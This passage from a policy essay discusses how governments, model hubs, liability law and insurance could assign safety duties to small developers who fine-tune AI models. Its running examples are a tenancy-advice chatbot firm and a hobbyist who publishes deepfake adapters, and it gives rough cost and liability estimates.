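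This evidence suggests that friction deters mildly curious people with no technical skill but does little against organised communities. It also works better when several services act at about the same time. Gomes adds that people are less likely to move to unsupervised services if they have a lawful and affordable alternative. That could help keep ordinary developers on hubs that moderate, but there is no lawful alternative for someone who wants sexual pictures of a real woman without her consent.

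If a hub announces a ban before enforcing it, users have time to copy the affected models. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour "downloading all the celebrities" before they could disappear, and the notice period in 2025 gave archivists time to do the same on a larger scale. Uploaders do need a chance to recover their work or appeal, so a hub could block public downloads on the day it announces a ban but let uploaders retrieve their own lawful files for another month.

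## What duties could small developers actually meet?

Governments can also put duties directly on developers who modify models. Williams and colleagues would support this only if two conditions hold. First, the modification must have raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or be likely enough to have done so. Second, the duty must meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what the upstream developer's duties already achieve.

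Few small developers meet both conditions. The tenancy firm would probably obey a new rule, but its chatbot hardly poses an unacceptable risk. Adapters for sexual deepfakes do pose one, but their makers are unlikely to fill in a regulator's form, so bans and removals would probably work better. A start-up that fine-tunes a leading open model to break into computer networks and sells it to security testers is more likely to meet both. It has a reason to comply because it has a lawful business to protect, and one badly chosen customer could do great harm with the model.

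### Choosing whom to cover

A law needs a test that identifies developers like that start-up. Williams and colleagues want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure and hard to game, and don't cover too many people. They compare 15 criteria, and the table shows the main ones. They comment on gaming only for cost, compute and data, so most of the table's last column is inference.

| Criterion | Does it track risk? | Can the developer measure it? | Can people game it? |
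|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff or revenue | Poorly | Easily | Yes, through a small subsidiary |
| Compute or data used for the change | Poorly, since removing safeguards takes little of either | Fairly easily | Yes, by stopping just below the limit |
| Change to the safeguards | Fairly well for some risks | Easily if deliberate, only by testing if accidental | Partly, by not testing |
| Subject of the training data | Well for some risks | Not always, as weapons-related biology shades into ordinary biology | Partly, by mislabelling the data |
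| Size or compute of the original model | Only in combination with another criterion | If the upstream developer publishes it | Hardly |
| Gain in ability | Fairly well | Only by testing after the change | Partly, by choosing an easy test |

A developer's size is easy to check but barely predicts risk. Exempting everyone with fewer than ten employees would exempt nearly every maker of deepfake adapters. Size does predict what a developer can afford, so it is a better basis for deciding how demanding a duty should be than for deciding who has one.

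If the original model is itself regulated, Williams and colleagues would also regulate developers who knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or who have another reason to think the risk may be unacceptable, such as a warning from the upstream developer. These developers would have to register, then show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have reduced it.

A law limited to the most powerful models would exempt the tenancy firm at the first question. It would probably exempt the makers of deepfake adapters too, because ordinary image models are not among those models. The scheme therefore leaves the most clearly harmful modifications to criminal law and the hubs. The word "knowingly" fairly exempts people who weaken safeguards by accident, but it also gives developers a reason not to test. A legislator could reduce that problem by treating developers as knowing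 whatever the original model card warned them about.

### What each duty would cost

Williams and colleagues list possible duties but don't give their costs. The figures below are rough estimates, which assume that the firm's staff time costs €50 an hour and that in its first year the firm releases two versions of the chatbot and has two incidents to report. The hobbyist publishes one adapter and doesn't pay herself.

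| Duty | Tenancy firm, first year | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Registering with an authority | 2 hours (€100) | Half an hour, and probably her real name |
| Updating the inherited model card | 4 hours (€200) | Half an hour |
| Re-running a standard safety test | 10 hours (€500) and €10 for a processor | 3 hours, if a suitable test exists |
| Reporting incidents | 4 hours (€200) | 1 hour for each incident she hears of |
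| Keeping safeguards in place | 4 hours (€200) and €300 for running a filter | Nothing she can do after the upload |

The firm would spend about €1,500 in total, or 5 percent of its assumed profit of €30,000. The true figure could easily be half or double that, but the estimate is near the low end of what small firms reported spending on GDPR compliance. The hobbyist would spend about four hours, roughly as long as she took to make the adapter.

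Registration achieves the least for the effort it requires. It would help regulators learn who modifies models, which Williams and colleagues count as an advantage, but it doesn't make any model safer. If everyone had to register and an official spent ten minutes on each of the 2,500 models that appear on Hugging Face every day, the authority would need more than 50 people working only on this. Registration makes more sense for a few dozen firms like the hacking start-up.

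Updating the model card takes little work and helps whoever modifies the model next. Williams and colleagues point to EU food law, which requires a business to know who supplied a product and who received it. A hobbyist who publishes an adapter can name the model she started from and state what she changed, but she can't know who downloads it.

Testing duties for small developers could follow the rules for medicines and aircraft. The maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original. A company that modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplementary certificate, though minor changes get lighter treatment. Similarly, a tenancy firm could show that its fine-tuned chatbot refuses about as many harmful requests as the model it downloaded.

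Measuring the difference between the two models takes more requests than a beginner might expect. Suppose both comply with about a fifth of unsafe requests. If the firm sends each model 440, chance alone can shift the measured difference by about five percentage points either way. Narrowing that to two points takes about 3,000 requests per model. Running that many costs little, but somebody has to know they are needed. The hobbyist has a different problem, because what her adapter produces depends on the model and the other adapters that strangers combine it with.

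Incident reports are useful when the developer hears about incidents. Tenants will complain to the firm, and a fault it reports may affect everyone who uses the same base model. The hobbyist will rarely hear about incidents.

Keeping safeguards in place has the most direct effect on users. The firm can leave the upstream developer's filter switched on and mix examples of refusals into its training data. The hobbyist can avoid removing safeguards herself, but she can't control whether they stay in place on other people's computers.

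Neither the firm nor the hobbyist could produce a full safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer might only have to show that its version stays within the limits of the upstream developer's safety case. They also warn that there may be too few experts to write good safety cases if many more developers need them. Realistic duties would be the card, the test and the safeguards for the firm, and only the card for the hobbyist.

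### Who should be responsible?

Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance advising small developers to choose models that come with documentation and a way to report incidents, and to assess any change they suspect of raising the risk. They would then require upstream developers to take modification into account. Meanwhile, governments would record harms and check whether modified models caused them. They would impose targeted duties on modifiers only if they found enough such cases. This approach puts little burden on small developers, but it depends on tracing harms to particular models, which hardly anyone can do yet.

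In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Model creators would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for showing where a file came from, product builders for what their systems may do, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, once wanted something like drug approval for software but now prefers the way governments regulate cars. Manufacturers certify vehicles, drivers pass tests, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

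Slater takes much the same view. For example, a 2025 California law required providers of operating systems to ask users' ages when they set up an account. But volunteers maintain some versions of the Linux operating system that have no central accounts. Legislators later exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater concludes that the age rules can still apply where a company has the means to follow them, and that openness alone shouldn't exempt anyone.

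The principle works well for the tenancy firm, which controls its data, its server and what the chatbot tells people. It gives less guidance on published weights, because only the user has any control after the upload.

In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) rejects any exemption for open models, arguing that their developers can't monitor or limit misuse, or withdraw a faulty version. Harris wants registration and licensing, mandatory incident reports, and liability, extending in part to hubs and cloud hosts, for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". But Harris accepts thresholds, and would allow a release if the developer can show that people can't repurpose the model for harm.

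The suggested thresholds are low, though, and a model that met any one of them would have to be registered. They include more than 10 billion parameters, a training cost above $100,000 and the ability to make highly realistic images. Training the tenancy firm's base model would cost about $1.5 million at the processor prices used earlier, and the hobbyist's base model can presumably make realistic images. If modified versions of such models also count, most small developers would need to register.

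Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on uses and harms, because a model usually can't distinguish malicious requests from benign ones. They would start by requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They admit that nobody yet has a good way to divide liability for misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but argues that some safety measures belong in the model.

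Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make such an exception for child abuse images, which are harmful however they are used. They also exclude cases where people rely on faulty legal or medical advice, for which they think studying the model makes sense. Their argument therefore has little bearing on the tenancy firm, whose most likely failure is a wrong answer to an honest question.

### What a victim would have to prove

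A developer can be sued without being on a list of covered developers. According to Lawfare, tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs, gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. To win a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer owed her this duty and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

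A tenant who lost her deposit after relying on a legal chatbot at least knows which firm to sue. She would need to show that the chatbot's answer was wrong, that a careful firm would have caught the mistake, and that she would otherwise have kept her money. Common-law courts often don't compensate purely financial loss from carelessness, although they make an exception for some professional advice. The firm's terms may also hinder her claim. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) lists several providers that describe their product as legal information or self-help and disclaim liability for it.

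Giving a model away does not in itself protect a developer from liability. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the supposed immunity of open-source developers rests on an old and discredited idea that charities shouldn't have to pay for the harm they cause.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is more lenient toward volunteers. If a company builds the hobbyist's free adapter into a commercial app, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the adapter's defects. A larger manufacturer that buys software from a small firm can also agree not to recover the cost of a claim from that firm. The victim can still claim against either of them.

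Scholars disagree about which kind of liability suits AI. An article summarised by The ALI Adviser favours negligence because that standard is flexible enough to cover everything from poor security to open releases, and it takes account of a risky activity's benefits to others. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect different uses and harms to need different rules. Until courts settle this, a small developer can't easily find out how much care is enough.

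### A developer with nothing to lose

Even a clear rule gives a poor developer little reason to be careful, because nobody can collect more than the developer owns. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the yearly probability of a serious error by d. If the error would cause harm H and the firm has assets A, the threat of a lawsuit makes the precaution worthwhile for the firm only if

d × min(H, A) > c

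Suppose the chatbot misstates a rule on deposits and 400 tenants lose €1,000 each, or €400,000 in total. Regular legal checks cost the firm €5,000 a year and cut the annual probability of such an error from 5 to 1 percent, which saves tenants an average of €16,000 a year. But if the firm has only €50,000 to lose, the checks save it at most €2,000 a year on average, so a firm that considers only its own finances will skip them.

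This assumes every tenant sues, and few will. Amir and colleagues point out that suing takes the legal knowledge and money that people lacked when they turned to a chatbot. They consider legal chatbots especially prone to this problem, since a start-up with hardly any assets can advise thousands of people.

A lawsuit could cost the hobbyist her own savings, but in practice her pseudonym protects her better than any limit on liability would.

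### Insurance and safe harbours

Amir and colleagues propose liability insurance with premiums that depend on how well a chatbot performs. The insurer would monitor the chatbot against agreed thresholds and pay users under fixed rules, without a trial. In the example above, the insurer would expect to pay out €20,000 a year without the legal checks and €4,000 with them. If the insurer passed the difference on, the firm would save €16,000 in premiums by spending €5,000 on checks.

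The firm has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. With the checks in place, its expected liability is 1 percent of €50,000, or €500 a year, and the premium would be at least €4,000. So the law, or customers such as a city council, would have to require it. The checks and the premium together would take 30 percent of the firm's profit. Some firms would close their chatbots, leaving some of their users without advice.

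Insurers already sell policies for AI liability, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), which warns that cover can make firms careless if nobody verifies their precautions. A small firm may not need a special policy, because brokers generally expect existing insurance to cover most or all of the AI problems seen so far, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, warns that unpredictable verdicts could make insurance unobtainable for companies too small to bear their own losses. Insurers are also most reluctant to cover losses that happen together, which could occur if thousands of firms fine-tuning the same base model made the same mistake at once.

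A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they take certain steps. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated code to donated food. The common law held food donors liable like anyone else, until legislatures gave them partial protection. A 1996 American law, for instance, protects people who give food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. Gomes describes a similar proposal from the R Street Institute, a think tank, to broadly protect developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools.

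The hobbyist could qualify for a safe harbour by naming her base model, passing on its warnings and not advertising a harmful use. That would take her half an hour and would exclude most deepfake adapters, because their descriptions state their purpose. The firm's safe harbour should also depend on test results and a working filter. If publishing a document were enough, firms would comply only symbolically, as happened with cookie banners.

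### Sharing the work

Many of the hours in the cost table go to tasks, such as setting up a test, that a hub could do once instead of thousands of developers each doing them. Testing 2,500 new models a day, with an hour of processor time at $3 for each, would cost the hub about $2.7 million a year. If it tested only models that reach 200 downloads, roughly one in seven, the cost would fall to about $400,000. Hubs would want legal protection before taking this on, because of California's hosting rule.

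Hubs could also fill in part of a model card automatically. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that records the models a model descends from, the other models whose outputs shaped its training, and how it behaves in realistic attempts at misuse. They want the data to be machine-readable and digitally signed so that a hub can carry it over when somebody fine-tunes the model. The hobbyist's card would then start with her base model's warnings.

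Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people, but they reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. That description fits an engineer at a large company better than it fits a four-person advice firm. A plain warning that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals would help such a firm more than a longer card would.

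Model cards are the only one of these tools with good figures on uptake, and nearly all popular models already have one. Hugging Face's template has optional sections on risks and limitations, but developers often write little in them. Adding a few required questions to the upload form might therefore achieve more than publishing another guidance document.

Nobody seems to have published comparable figures on how many small developers use free safety tests, regulatory sandboxes or advice services. Small British firms relied on their regulator's guidance on the GDPR, so a helpline for model developers seems worth trying. It would be cheap, and regulators could log the questions to learn which rules people can't follow.
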